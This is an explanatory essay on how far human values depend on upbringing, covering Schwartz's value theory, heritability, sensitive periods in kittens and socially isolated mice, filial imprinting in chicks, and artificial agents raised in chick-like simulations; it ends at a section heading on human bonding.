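# How far human values depend on upbringing, attachment and social environment

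## What does it mean for human values to depend on upbringing?

The question of how far human values depend on upbringing is part of the debate over nature and nurture. People are born with drives such as hunger and the wish for company, and nearly all of them grow up among people who feed, comfort, scold and talk to them. By adulthood, most care about their friends and family, want others to think well of them, and hold views about what is fair. To find out how much of this depends on their surroundings, researchers have studied children from orphanages, a few children who grew up in isolation, children in communes, adoptees and twins. They have also studied young birds and run field experiments.

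The question also matters in practice, because some AI researchers propose giving a future system drives modelled on human ones, hoping it will come to care about people. If those drives produce humanlike values only in something like a human childhood, the builders will also have to provide that childhood or find a substitute.

### Values and innate drives

A value is a lasting goal or standard that guides what a person does and approves of. It need not be morally good, so power over others can be a value just as caring for them can. Shalom Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles. Values are more abstract than attitudes, which concern a particular object or action. Equality is a value, for example, while opposition to a particular tax is an attitude. People also rank their values. Nearly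 everyone gives some weight to both safety and adventure, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

Schwartz sorts values into ten kinds, according to the goal behind each.

| Value | What it aims at | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people, and of nature | self-transcendence |
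| Power | status, and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by society's standards | self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | one's own pleasure | between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | novelty and challenge | openness to change |
| Self-direction | thinking and acting independently | openness to change |
| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
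| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking their expectations | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for inherited customs and ideas | conservation |

The last column reflects two dimensions. One runs from self-transcendence, concern for the welfare of others, to self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and dominance. The other runs from openness to change to conservation, which here means order, restraint and attachment to the way things are. Values at opposite ends tend to conflict, since a person pursuing a promotion has less time for a colleague in trouble. Schwartz reports evidence for this pattern of conflicts in samples from 67 nations. When researchers in 18 countries added local values they thought the list might have missed, the additions fitted into the existing ten. When people discuss "normal values" in connection with upbringing, they mostly mean self-transcendence,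 in the sense of whether a person comes to care about others at all.

Schwartz derives the ten values from requirements that everyone faces: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival of groups. These shared requirements may explain why the same ten values turn up everywhere, but they don't explain how a particular child comes to hold them.

An innate drive, by contrast, is a motivation that is built in by the genes and exists before any learning about its objects. A newborn can be hungry without having any idea of bread. Similarly, the social instincts, meaning whatever lies behind compassion, attachment, the wish for approval and similar responses to other people, need not contain the concept of kindness or any other concept that an adult could put into words. There is no reason to expect a separate drive for each value in the table.

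In a simple model of how upbringing shapes values, the brain registers events as good when they satisfy a drive and bad when they frustrate it. Learning then spreads that feeling to whatever came before the event, which may be a face, an action or eventually an idea. Suppose a small child likes it when her father smiles at her. He smiles when she shares her toys, so she shares them to get the smile. After some years she may come to value sharing for its own sake, wanting to share even when he isn't there and disapproving of children who don't. If he had smiled when she won fights instead, the same drive might have led her to value winning.

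This model is only a sketch, because nobody has a full list of the human drives or knows exactly how the learning works. The experience it refers to also continues into adulthood. According to Schwartz, adults tend to give more importance to values they can easily act on and less to values their circumstances block, so people whose jobs give them freedom come to value self-direction more and conformity less. Power and security follow the opposite pattern, mattering more to people who have lacked money or safety. An adult's values may therefore depend partly on upbringing and a good deal on later experience.

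### Three claims in one sentence

Hardly anyone denies that drives and experience both matter. The trouble starts with the sentence "values depend on upbringing", which people use for at least three claims:

- The necessity claim: without some kind of social environment, a person will not develop normal values.
- The content claim: the environment settles which values a person ends up with, out of the many that human beings can hold.
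- The differences claim: differences in upbringing explain why the adults in a population differ from one another in their values.

A trait can need a certain kind of upbringing to develop even if differences in upbringing explain little of why people differ in it. In *Individual Differences and the Canalization of Human Behavior*, the behaviour geneticists Turkheimer and Gottesman (1991) explain this with a reaction norm, a graph that gives the average outcome for every combination of genes and environment. For intelligence, they argue, the graph is nearly flat across the range of ordinary families and drops steeply at the deprived end. Researchers who compared only ordinary families would therefore find that the home explains very little, while researchers who compared ordinary families with very poor institutions would find that it matters enormously, and both would be right. Turkheimer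 and Gottesman conclude that variation in the normal family environment may have little to do with differences in intelligence, even though that environment remains crucial to its development.

They draw a parallel with ducklings, which in the wild respond to the calls of their own kind and probably vary little in how they respond to those of other species. Experiments by the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb showed that this normal response doesn't develop reliably unless ducklings hear calls while still in the egg. So an environment can be necessary for a trait but explain almost none of the natural differences in it, when every animal gets the environment it needs. An environment can also be necessary without determining the trait's content. Under natural conditions, ducklings all develop much the same response, rather than one of many that depends on what they hear.

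Upbringing can also shape what people value without being necessary for them to value anything. Children adopt the cuisine they grow up with, but a child with no cuisine to copy would still like some foods better than others.

### Language as a worked example

For language, the necessity and content claims hold. The differences claim holds only in part, and how far depends on which people we compare.

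The evidence that children need exposure to language to acquire it comes from people born deaf. Many of them cannot follow speech, and most grow up where nobody signs, so they may spend years with little language they can take in. *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure* (Cheng, Roth and colleagues, 2023) examined 22 deaf adults who began daily contact with American Sign Language at ages ranging from birth to 14. Those who started later were worse at judging whether signed sentences were grammatical. On a scale where zero means guessing, the eight who had signing by age three averaged about 2.1, and the six who started at 11 or later averaged about 0.9. Late starters also had less volume in the brain regions that handle language, but not in comparison regions that handle movement and touch. The sample is small and the scores are scattered (one woman who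 started at 12 did about as well as the average early signer). Everyone in the sample eventually learned a language, so the study directly measures only the effect of delay. Still, given that effect, it seems unlikely that grammar would have appeared with no exposure at all.

A child needs a language, and any human language seems to do. Which one the child speaks is a matter of content, and adoption shows how completely the child's surroundings determine it. Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, tested 21 young people who had been adopted from China at 6 to 25 months old and had heard and spoken only French since. At ages 10 to 17, they did as well as native French speakers on tests of sentence recall and word comprehension, and somewhat better at producing words. Brain scans did show a trace of the early months that nobody would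 have noticed from listening to them. While holding French sounds in memory, the adoptees showed activity more like that of Chinese–French bilinguals than like that of children who had only ever known French. That trace may come from the early exposure to Chinese, the late start in French, or both.

Some people are better with words than others who speak the same language. To study why, Tosto, Hayiou-Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *The Genetic Architecture of Oral Language, Reading Fluency, and Reading Comprehension*, compared identical and fraternal twins in several thousand British families. They estimated that the heritability of oral language, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, was 27 percent at age 7, 47 percent at 12 and 55 percent at 16. The tests changed between those ages, which may account for some of the rise. Upbringing can explain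 only part of the remainder, which also includes chance and measurement error.

Tosto and colleagues included only families who spoke nothing but English at home, so the largest environmental influence on a child's language did not vary and could not explain any of the differences between the teenagers. The last figure therefore does not mean that 55 percent of a teenager's English is in the genes. Suppose equal numbers of teenagers from Montreal, who grew up speaking French, and from London, who did not, take a French vocabulary test. Suppose also that genes account for 55 percent of the variance within each city, and that the two averages lie ten within-city standard deviations apart. The gap between the cities adds 25 units of variance to the one unit within each, so the genetic share of the total falls from 55 percent to 0.55/26, or about 2 percent. The genes have the same effects as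 before, but the range of environments is wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry puts the general point strongly, saying that methods for estimating heritability provide no information about what causes a trait to develop in an individual.

### Carrying the distinction over to values

The same mistakes are easier to make with values, and people make them in both directions. One mistake is to conclude, from children who suffered terribly in orphanages, that parents must shape their children's characters by how warm or strict they are. The orphanage evidence concerns extreme deprivation, where children lack things that nearly every family provides. It could be sound even if growing up in one ordinary home rather than another made no lasting difference.

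Twin studies can lead to the opposite mistake. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath found in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* that German children resembled their parents in values mainly because of shared genes. This counts against one version of the differences claim. It doesn't show whether a child needs a family, because every child in the study had one, and 90 percent of the families were middle class or upper middle class. It also tells us little about content, since all the families lived in two states of one country. If half of them had come from a society with very different ideas about obedience, the environment might have explained far more.

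Differences between cultures are evidence that social environment affects which values people hold, but they do not settle whether people need a social upbringing to have values at all. If people in one country rank tradition high and people in another rank self-direction high, their surroundings probably contributed. But both groups grew up among other people, so the comparison cannot show what either would value if they had not.

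### What researchers can measure

All of this assumes that researchers can measure values, which they usually do by asking people. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as one who likes to be in charge and tell others what to do, and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person resembles them. Kandler and colleagues used a shortened version with children aged 7 to 11 and their parents, and both generations put power last and benevolence at or near the top. *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) tested a revised questionnaire, which splits the ten values into 19, and found that it measured 15 of them reliably in the vast majority of 49 cultural groups. Even when their answers are reliable, people may describe themselves too favorably. Self-report is also difficult because, as Schwartz (2022) points out, people are rarely conscious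 of their values in everyday decisions and tend to notice them only when two conflict.

Games with real money avoid some of these problems. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum with a stranger, who has no say. *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword* describes a version in which young people divide ten points, worth one euro in all. The other player cannot reward or punish them, so any gift looks like generosity. But some participants changed their gift after seeing what a peer had given, so a single decision reflects the immediate situation as well as any lasting goal. The two methods agree to some extent. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* cites an experiment by Tao and Au with 257 university students, in which those who rated benevolence and universalism highly gave more away, and those who rated power and achievement highly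 gave less.

Two other measures come from work with troubled or very young children. Questionnaires on callous-unemotional traits measure low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion, a combination that researchers have linked to later psychopathy. Observers can study attachment, a young child's lasting bond with particular caregivers, by watching whom the child turns to when frightened and whether that person's presence comforts the child.

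Most studies of deprivation, meaning the absence of care or stimulation that nearly all children receive, were designed to examine children's health, development and relationships, so they measured mental health and social behaviour. Few directly measured what the children, or the adults they became, valued. A man who spent his early years in an institution may find friendship difficult and still rank other people's welfare as high as anyone does, and a man with excellent social skills may care about nobody. Callous-unemotional traits come closest to a measure of values, since someone who feels no guilt and little empathy probably lacks something that benevolence requires. Hyperactivity or awkwardness with strangers is much weaker evidence of what a person cares about.

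## What surroundings does a developing brain rely on?

If people need a social environment to develop normal values, researchers should be able to say what that environment must provide and when. Neuroscientists have answered this kind of question for vision. Psychologists who write about early neglect often borrow their answer, so this section starts with the vision experiments.

### Two ways experience changes a brain

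Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, divided the effects of experience into two kinds. Experience-expectant development relies on input that almost every member of a species receives, such as light and the edges of objects. The brain "expects" this input only in the sense that it was present in every generation, so brains could evolve to rely on it for part of their wiring. Experience-dependent development stores information particular to an individual's life, such as where the food is or the words of the local language.

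Greenough and colleagues link each kind of experience to a different way of building connections. In the first, the brain makes a surplus of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, largely on its own schedule, and input then determines which ones survive. In the second, new synapses form in response to events. Rats that grew up in groups in large cages, with toys that changed daily, had 20 to 25 percent more synapses per nerve cell in part of the visual cortex than rats that grew up alone in bare cages. Middle-aged rats also grew longer nerve-cell branches in the complex cages, so this kind of change is not limited to early life. Greenough and colleagues avoid calling those cages "enriched" because they are rich only compared with a laboratory rat's usual dull surroundings.

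Greenough and colleagues list the social system and the roles of specific individuals among the things that experience-dependent processes store. Loyalty to particular people and local ideas about duty might be experience-dependent in the same way. Finding other people rewarding at all might instead be experience-expectant, but the evidence Greenough and colleagues give for experience-expectant processes comes mostly from vision, and they warn that other brain systems may work differently. If values do divide this way, the necessity claim would have a deadline, unlike the content claim.

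### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in young kittens and reopened it later. The cats then saw very badly with that eye, because most cells in the visual cortex no longer responded to it and responded instead to the eye that had stayed open.

Later work on monkeys by the same laboratory showed how this happens. Early in life, the nerve fibres that carry signals from the two eyes overlap in the cortex. Normally both sets then retreat about equally, leaving alternating bands roughly 0.4 millimetres wide, one for each eye. If one eye is closed, its fibres retreat further than usual and its bands end up narrow, while the open eye's fibres keep more of the area where the two sets overlapped.

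The two eyes appear to compete. Closing one eye causes a much more severe and lasting deficit in that eye than closing both eyes causes in either. If connections died simply from lack of use, the harm to each closed eye should be the same in both cases.

The sensitive period, when input has an unusually large and lasting effect on development, then ends. Kittens are most vulnerable in their first two months, and closing an eye after three or four months does almost nothing if they have seen normally until then. But kittens raised in the dark for six, eight or even ten months remain highly vulnerable. Age alone therefore doesn't end the period, and even a little normal vision can start the process that protects against later deprivation. *Oligodendrocytes and myelin limit neuronal plasticity in visual cortex* identifies myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres that thickens as animals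 mature, as another factor that likely helps end the period.

Some authors distinguish sensitive periods from critical ones. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* reserves "critical" for periods when missing input causes permanent loss. Many animal researchers use the word more loosely, so "critical period" in the title of a mouse study doesn't necessarily mean that the damage is permanent.

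### The expectable environment

In 1939, long before anyone counted synapses, the psychoanalyst Heinz Hartmann argued that a newborn is already adapted to an "average expectable environment", which includes a mother who cares for it. John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, later gave the idea an evolutionary basis, arguing that an instinctive system works properly only in surroundings like those in which it evolved. For human infants, he thought those surroundings were small groups of hunter-gatherers living among predators, where a baby who stayed close to a caregiver was more likely to survive.

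Bowlby's account explains why babies would have an innate drive for closeness. It is less clear how far modern surroundings can differ from ancestral ones before development goes wrong. A modern city flat has little in common with a hunter-gatherer camp except that both have familiar adults in them.

In a presidential address to the Society for Research in Child Development, published in 1992, the developmental psychologist Sandra Scarr argued that an infant needs protective adults and a surrounding social group, and that an older child needs a supportive family, other children and chances to learn how to live as an adult. Provided a child has these, she thought, the details of upbringing matter little to whether development is normal, and most differences between children reflect their genes. She reasoned partly that children help to make their own environments, since a sociable child draws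 more conversation from adults and seeks out more company. She did not count abusive or neglectful homes as good enough for normal development.

Scarr's position still has defenders. Whitehurst (2018), writing for the Brookings Institution, proposes a "good-enough model" in which human brains develop normally in a wide range of environments. He contrasts it with the standard view that early, intensive attention from nurturing adults improves the prospects of children from every social class.

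Diana Baumrind and Jacquelyne Faye Jackson both replied to Scarr in 1993. Baumrind, who studied parenting styles, objected in "The Average Expectable Environment Is Not Good Enough" that Scarr had not said where the normal range ends, and that merely normal development is a low standard. In her own research, parents who combined warmth with firm demands tended to have more competent children. She also feared that parents would take less responsibility if they heard they made little difference. Jackson questioned the assumptions behind twin and adoption research, and argued that it could not justify Scarr's doubts about intervention programmes. She was particularly concerned that African American children would be harmed if policymakers took those doubts seriously.

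Scarr replied the same year and gave culture a larger role. She argued that a culture sets people's opportunities and defines which differences among them are acceptable. Within those limits, she still attributed most individual differences to genes. Her view is compatible with the content claim, because two cultures could both be good enough and still teach children to value different things.

Baumrind seems right that Scarr did not define the boundary of a good-enough home. If a home counts as good enough whenever its children turn out normally, then good-enough homes produce normal children by definition. To test Scarr's claim, researchers have to specify the acceptable range in advance, by what adults do rather than by how the children turn out. Baumrind's fear about parental responsibility doesn't count against the claim, since a claim can have bad effects and still be true. Her question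 about whether children could do better than they do now is a stronger objection. Even if existing differences between families explain little, a kind of upbringing that few families now provide might help.

### Do social motives have a sensitive period?

Researchers can test whether company affects the developing brain as light does by isolating animals for a limited time, returning them to company, and comparing the results at different ages. They have done this mainly with mice, which leave their mothers at about 21 days old.

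In *A critical period for social experience-dependent oligodendrocyte maturation and myelination*, Makinodan and colleagues (2012) isolated mice for two weeks immediately after weaning. The mice's prefrontal cortex, which is involved in social behaviour and decision-making, then worked abnormally and had defective myelin. Neither problem went away when the mice were housed with other mice again. According to the review *Adaptive myelination from fish to man*, isolation in the fourth and fifth weeks of life had these effects, but isolation after the sixth week did not.

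In *Prefrontal parvalbumin interneurons require juvenile social experience to establish adult social behavior* (2020), Bicks, Yamamuro and colleagues isolated male mice from day 21 to day 35 and then housed them with others until adulthood. As adults, they interacted less with unfamiliar mice. Two weeks of isolation in adulthood, followed by a month of group housing, had no such effect. Moving young mice to a cage of strangers without isolating them first had no lasting effect either, so regrouping probably did not cause the change.

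Bicks and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Certain inhibitory cells in the prefrontal cortex became briefly more active just before a normally reared mouse first approached another mouse, but not in isolated mice. The isolated mice's cells had looked normal at the end of the isolation but then failed to mature. When the researchers activated these cells with a drug in adulthood, the isolated mice again preferred another mouse to an object, so isolation had not destroyed their capacity to seek company.

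The effects may also be easier to reverse than the 2012 results suggested. In *Effects of the mode of re-socialization after juvenile social isolation*, Makinodan, Ikawa and colleagues (2017) point out that the isolated mice in the earlier work had rejoined companions that had also been isolated. They instead put some isolated mice with three littermates that had grown up together. By day 65 the formerly isolated mice in these groups had normal myelin and normal sociability, although two measures of how strongly the prefrontal cortex responded to a strange mouse remained below normal. Mice that joined other formerly isolated mice regained neither normal myelin nor normal sociability. The myelin comparison used only three animals per group, but the behavioural one used 12 to 16. If myelin helps to end sensitive periods in social circuits, as it may in vision, the thin myelin could mean that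 the period was still open, like that of the kittens raised in the dark, but none of these experiments tested that idea.

Later company doesn't always fully reverse the effects of isolation. *Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent Decision-Making in Adulthood* describes female mice that spent days 31 to 60 alone and then joined mixed groups, in which about half the animals had always had company. More than three weeks later, they still had less of a protein found in myelin-forming cells. Their isolation was longer and began later than in the 2017 study, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. *Impaired adult myelination in the prefrontal cortex of socially isolated mice* (2012) found that prolonged isolation also changed behaviour and myelination in adult mice, but their behaviour returned to normal once they had company again.

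Researchers disagree more about what early isolation does to social behaviour. In *Dysregulation of prefrontal parvalbumin interneurons leads to adult aggression*, mice isolated in adolescence attacked sooner and for longer as adults, while mice isolated in adulthood did not. In *NARP-related alterations in the excitatory and inhibitory circuitry of socially isolated mice*, isolated mice were as sociable as others but failed to distinguish a new mouse from a familiar one.

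Yamamuro, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Continued post-weaning social isolation is associated with persistent, sex-specific changes in sociability*, tracked 96 mice in groups of four for 15 hours at a time. Mice that had lived alone since weaning generally kept further apart than mice housed together, and had fewer encounters at day 35 but not at day 63. Other effects differed by sex, and the paper cites earlier studies in which isolation made males more sociable. The isolated mice met near-strangers in the test while the others met cage mates, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the difference. Isolated housing also continued throughout the study, so the experiment can't show whether the early weeks mattered most.

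Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026) found lower social motivation and more fear in isolated mice, and concluded that an anxious, watchful state drove much of their avoidance (*Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*). A mouse that keeps its distance may have little interest in company or may be afraid, and the difference matters for the study of values because a frightened animal may still want companions.

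*Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring how a social drive shapes what an animal wants. It tested whether mice came to prefer bedding they associated with company. Adolescent mice learned this preference readily, but untreated 98-day-old adults showed no significant preference. This resembles the simple model of value learning, in which a good feeling about an event extends to whatever came with it, except that here the learning weakens with age. A single dose of psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine restored the learning in adults. The effect was gone within a week for ketamine but lasted at least four weeks for ibogaine.

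These results suggest that mice learn from social rewards most easily when young, but not that mice who miss this early period lose anything permanently. Age explained only about 11 percent of the variation in the data used to map the period. A mouse can also like the bedding it shared with companions without caring what happens to them.

### From kittens to neglected children

Several recent reviews apply the same framework to children. Nelson and Gabard-Durnam (2020), in *Early Adversity and Critical Periods*, suggest treating adversity as a violation of the expectable environment. McLaughlin and Gabard-Durnam start from the visual system and argue that missing out on expected experiences, or having unexpected ones such as trauma, can alter development in ways that make mental illness more likely. This helps explain how neglect can harm a child even when nobody has attacked them.

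*Beyond Adversity* extends the idea to caregiving that is inconsistent or unpredictable. But all parents are inconsistent at times, so this broader definition makes it harder to draw the boundary that Scarr's critics asked for.

In humans, the evidence is strongest for vision. Greenough and colleagues cite people born with cataracts who, for at least two weeks after surgery, could tell a square from a triangle only by counting the corners. For language, the evidence includes deaf adults whose grammar suffered when they began signing late. Anatomists have also found that the human brain forms a surplus of synapses. Their number stabilizes at one to two years of age in the visual cortex, but only at 10 to 14 in the frontal cortex. If human social motives have a sensitive period, it could therefore last much longer than the one for vision, but synapse counts alone can't establish that it exists.

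Orphanage studies provide the most direct human evidence on early social deprivation. But *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* notes that they make it hard to separate the timing of deprivation from its duration. A child who leaves an institution at three instead of one has spent longer without a family and is also older when that period ends. Researchers can separate the two in mice by isolating them for two weeks at different ages, but they cannot do that to children.

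Early company may well matter as much for social motives as early light does for vision, but it probably works at least partly by a different mechanism. Light selects among surplus connections in the visual cortex, and nobody has shown that human company does the same in the circuits behind compassion. The clearest findings in isolated mice are that cells failed to mature and myelin stayed thin.

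## How does an innate drive attach itself to what the environment supplies?

Isolation experiments can show that a young mouse needs company, but not how it comes to prefer one companion to another. Researchers have worked out much of that process in birds, where it is called filial imprinting. A chick or duckling can walk soon after hatching, and it approaches almost any conspicuous object. After an hour or two with one object, the bird stays close to it, twitters softly beside it, calls shrilly when it disappears, and avoids anything unfamiliar. The object is normally the mother, but in a laboratory it can be a ball, a flashing light or a plastic cylinder.

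The British biologist Douglas Spalding described imprinting in 1873, and the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s. Lorenz noticed that some species depend more on learning than others. Newly hatched greylag geese would follow a human keeper but newly hatched curlews would not, apparently because curlews hatch with a fairly definite picture of a parent. He also claimed that imprinting needs no reward such as food or warmth, that it happens only in a short critical period, and that nothing can undo it. Bolhuis reviewed the evidence in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (1991) and found that the claim about rewards had held up much better than the other two.

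### An inborn bias and a separate memory

In the standard experiment, researchers hatch chicks in the dark, show each one an object about a day later, and then let it choose between that object and another. In 1985 Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn used a rotating red box and a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, a hen of the wild species from which domestic chickens descend. They trained some chicks on the box and some on the hen, and showed a third group only white light. As expected, hen-trained chicks favoured the hen more than box-trained chicks did. But all three groups favoured the hen more at 24 hours after training than at 2 hours, including the group that had seen neither object. The gap between the hen-trained and box-trained chicks stayed about the same. Something other than familiarity was drawing all the chicks towards the hen.

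This second influence didn't depend on seeing anything. Chicks that spent two hours in running wheels in complete darkness preferred the hen a day later, while chicks that sat undisturbed in the dark did not. The bias is inborn in the sense that it needs no experience of hens, but it needs some stimulation to develop.

To find out what the bias responds to, Johnson and Horn tested chicks with whole and altered stuffed hens. The chicks preferred an intact hen to a box covered with scraps of hen skin, but not to a hen whose parts were in the wrong places or to an object with only a hen's head and neck. They also didn't prefer the hen to a stuffed duck, or even to a stuffed polecat, a predator. So the bias seems to be towards a head and neck, but not specifically a chicken's. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that this conclusion rested mostly on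 indirect or negative evidence, such as chicks showing no preference between two objects. Later work has strengthened it. According to McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, researchers traced the attraction to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. They also found inborn preferences for lifelike motion, such as starting to move without being pushed, changing speed or moving like a walking animal.

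Learning a particular object depends on a small region of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. McCabe recounts that Horn and a colleague discovered the inborn bias when they compared several experiments in which researchers had destroyed this region. The damage eliminated learned preferences for boxes and cylinders but only weakened preferences for the stuffed hen. Later tests showed that chicks without an IMM still develop the usual bias towards hens, but can't tell the hen they were trained on from another one. They also still learn a task when the reward is a view of the imprinting object. The object evidently still attracts them, so they have probably lost the ability to recognise it, not their attraction to it.

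Drugs can also affect one system without the other. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that a nerve poison called DSP4 impairs imprinting at a dose that leaves the bias intact. Testosterone strengthens the preference of chicks trained on a hen but not of chicks trained on a box. In another experiment, researchers sent electrical pulses into the IMM at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, and the chicks later approached a light flashing at the same rate. Pulses in two visual areas did not have this effect. The chicks acted as if they had seen the light before, though nobody had shown it to them, which is strong evidence that the IMM stores information about the object.

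The bias toward hen-like objects affects where a chick goes, and therefore what it has a chance to learn about, but it doesn't stop the chick from learning about other objects. Chicks that had already developed the bias in the dark still learned the features of a red box when they were trained on one.

### What opens and closes the sensitive period

In domestic chicks, the sensitive period for imprinting lasts from about day one to day three. A thyroid hormone called T3 helps to open it. According to *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, T3 in the brain peaks immediately before hatching and rises again during imprinting, and chicks fail to imprint if researchers block its flow into the brain. Chicks four to six days old are usually too old to imprint, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that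 an injection of T3 reopens the period within about half an hour.

Imprinting itself largely closes the sensitive period. Once a chick knows one object well, it avoids strange ones and so never spends long enough near them to grow attached. *Imprinting and Attachment* notes that even the walls of an isolation cage can become familiar in this way. Ducklings reared in diffuse light, with no patterns to look at, stayed responsive for longer, much like the kittens raised in the dark. If researchers shut an imprinted chick in with a strange object, the chick loses its fear and can imprint on that object too. The ability to learn therefore outlasts the period in which a chick would normally use it. Age may still set an outer limit, because McCabe reports that thyroid hormone cannot extend the period beyond about ten days.

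T3 may also link the learning system to the inborn bias. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, trained chicks on a rotating red toy and then tested whether they preferred a moving-dot animation of a walking chick. Extra T3 strengthened the preference for the walking chick. *Fetal blockade of nicotinic acetylcholine transmission causes autism-like impairment* proposes that a chick's first imprint, on any moving object, brings T3 into the brain, which keeps the imprinting period open for longer. It also proposes that the T3 strengthens the inborn biases, so later imprinting tends to settle on living things. If this is right, a chick that first imprints on the wrong object has some chance of correcting the mistake.

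### When does a chick follow a box?

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the two systems might combine. Suppose that the pull of an object on a chick is

pull = b + 6h/(h + 1)

where b is the inborn bias towards that kind of object and h is the number of hours the chick has spent with it. Let b be 4 for a hen and 1 for a red box. The second term is learned familiarity, which is 3 after one hour, 4 after two and 5 after five, and never quite reaches 6. The chick approaches whichever object has the greater pull.

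| Early experience | Pull of box | Pull of hen | The chick approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 | the hen |
| 1 hour with the box | 4 | 4 | either |
| 5 hours with the box | 6 | 4 | the box |
| 5 hours with both | 6 | 9 | the hen |
| 5 hours with the box, then 1 with the hen | 6 | 7 | the hen |
| 2 hours with the hen, then 5 with the box | 6 | 8 | the hen |

The hen starts 3 points ahead, so a chick follows the box only if the box is more familiar by more than 3 points. That takes over an hour with the box and no hen around. If both are present from the start, the chick never follows the box, however long they are together. Chicks in a farmyard would therefore all follow hens. Like the calls that ducklings hear in the egg, their rearing would matter but wouldn't explain any differences between them.

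Removing the learned term simulates damage to the IMM. A chick trained on the box then prefers the hen by 4 to 1, and a chick trained on one hen is equally drawn to that hen and any other. The 1985 experiment can be simulated by starting the hen's bias at 1 and raising it to 4 over the next day. After half an hour with the box, the chick initially prefers the box by 3 to 1, but a day later it prefers the hen by 4 to 3.

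The model also predicts that some imprints are easier to reverse than others. After two hours with a hen, her pull is 8, and the box's pull can never exceed 7, so the chick won't switch to the box. A chick that begins with a box can switch to a hen, or to another box if it spends longer with the second. The experiments that Bolhuis reviews roughly fit this pattern. Chicks that lived with a coloured ball for three days preferred it, but reversed their preference after three days with a ball of another colour. Chicks that had spent two days with a toy windmill later imprinted on a moving cup, but chicks that had spent two days with a live hen did not. When both objects were live hens, the second could replace the first, so the preference that resists change is for hens over cups rather than for a particular hen.

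The model doesn't account for the possibility that a box-raised chick may run from a hen and so never spend the hour with her that would change its preference. It also treats old and new attachments alike, but in some experiments the first preference returned after a reversal, when the chicks had spent three days alone. So Lorenz was wrong that a bird can't change its attachment, although it doesn't simply forget the first one.

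### What early companions do to later mate choice

Early experience also affects which animals a bird courts as an adult. Lorenz attributed this to the same imprint, but it now looks like a separate process, called sexual imprinting. In one experiment that Bolhuis describes, young cockerels lived with an artificial object for 15 days, starting on day 1, 16 or 31. Those that started on day 1 or 16 grew strongly attached to the object but showed no sexual preference for it at five months. Those that started on day 31 showed no significant attachment at the time but later preferred the object as a mate.

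A bird's sexual preferences can also change after it grows up. Male zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches usually court Bengalese females. Three months of breeding with a zebra finch female shifted that preference, but not in males that had first gone through a series of choice tests with females of both species. Courting during those tests apparently fixed the preference.

Some preferences that look inborn depend on how parents behave. Young zebra finch males raised by two foster parents, one a zebra finch and the other a Bengalese finch, grew up to court their own species, which seemed to show an inborn bias. But the ethologist Carel ten Cate noticed that the zebra finch parent had interacted with them much more. When he reduced that contact, for example by putting the zebra finch parent behind wire mesh, the males' preference shifted towards Bengalese finches.

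Familiarity doesn't always make a mate more attractive. Japanese quail preferred first cousins both to the siblings they had grown up with and to unrelated birds, which would limit inbreeding while keeping mating within their own kind. The effect of an environment therefore depends on the drive it acts on, and the same nestmates can be attractive as company but unattractive as mates. Something similar may explain why people who grew up together in Israeli communes seldom married each other.

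### Raising artificial chicks

Chicks can grow up in a bare chamber where the only object they see is on a computer screen, so researchers can copy that upbringing in a simulation. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this with 312 artificial agents, each with a simulated body, a camera and a small neural network. Each agent was rewarded only for novelty, under one of three versions of artificial curiosity. After training, the researchers stopped the agents' learning to imitate the end of the sensitive period.

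All the real chicks imprinted, spending on average 88 percent of their time near the familiar object when the alternative was a blank screen. The agents averaged 59 percent, where 50 would be chance, and only 37 percent of them imprinted. Fewer could tell the object from another one when it was seen from new angles (87 percent of chicks and 5 percent of agents). The agents also differed far more from one another than the chicks did, despite having the same design and surroundings.

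Curiosity can stand in for a filial drive and produce something like sociability, even though it rewards an agent for seeking out what it doesn't yet know. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, raised curious agents in groups. When their learning was subject to a critical period, the agents came to seek each other out, probably because other agents were the least predictable things in sight.

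Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, gave agents a more direct drive, with a reward that grew as the object filled more of their view. The agents with the simplest network all learned to approach it. But the object and background had always appeared together, and when the object appeared against a new background, these agents no longer reliably chose it over an unfamiliar object. Chicks with the same visual experience still reliably chose the familiar object, and none of the agent designs tested matched them.

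These were small networks, and larger ones might do better. But the agents learned to pursue something slightly different, even though their reward depended on exactly the right object. The agents had the same things to look at as the chicks, so the chicks' success must depend partly on how they learn.

### How far human bonding resembles imprinting

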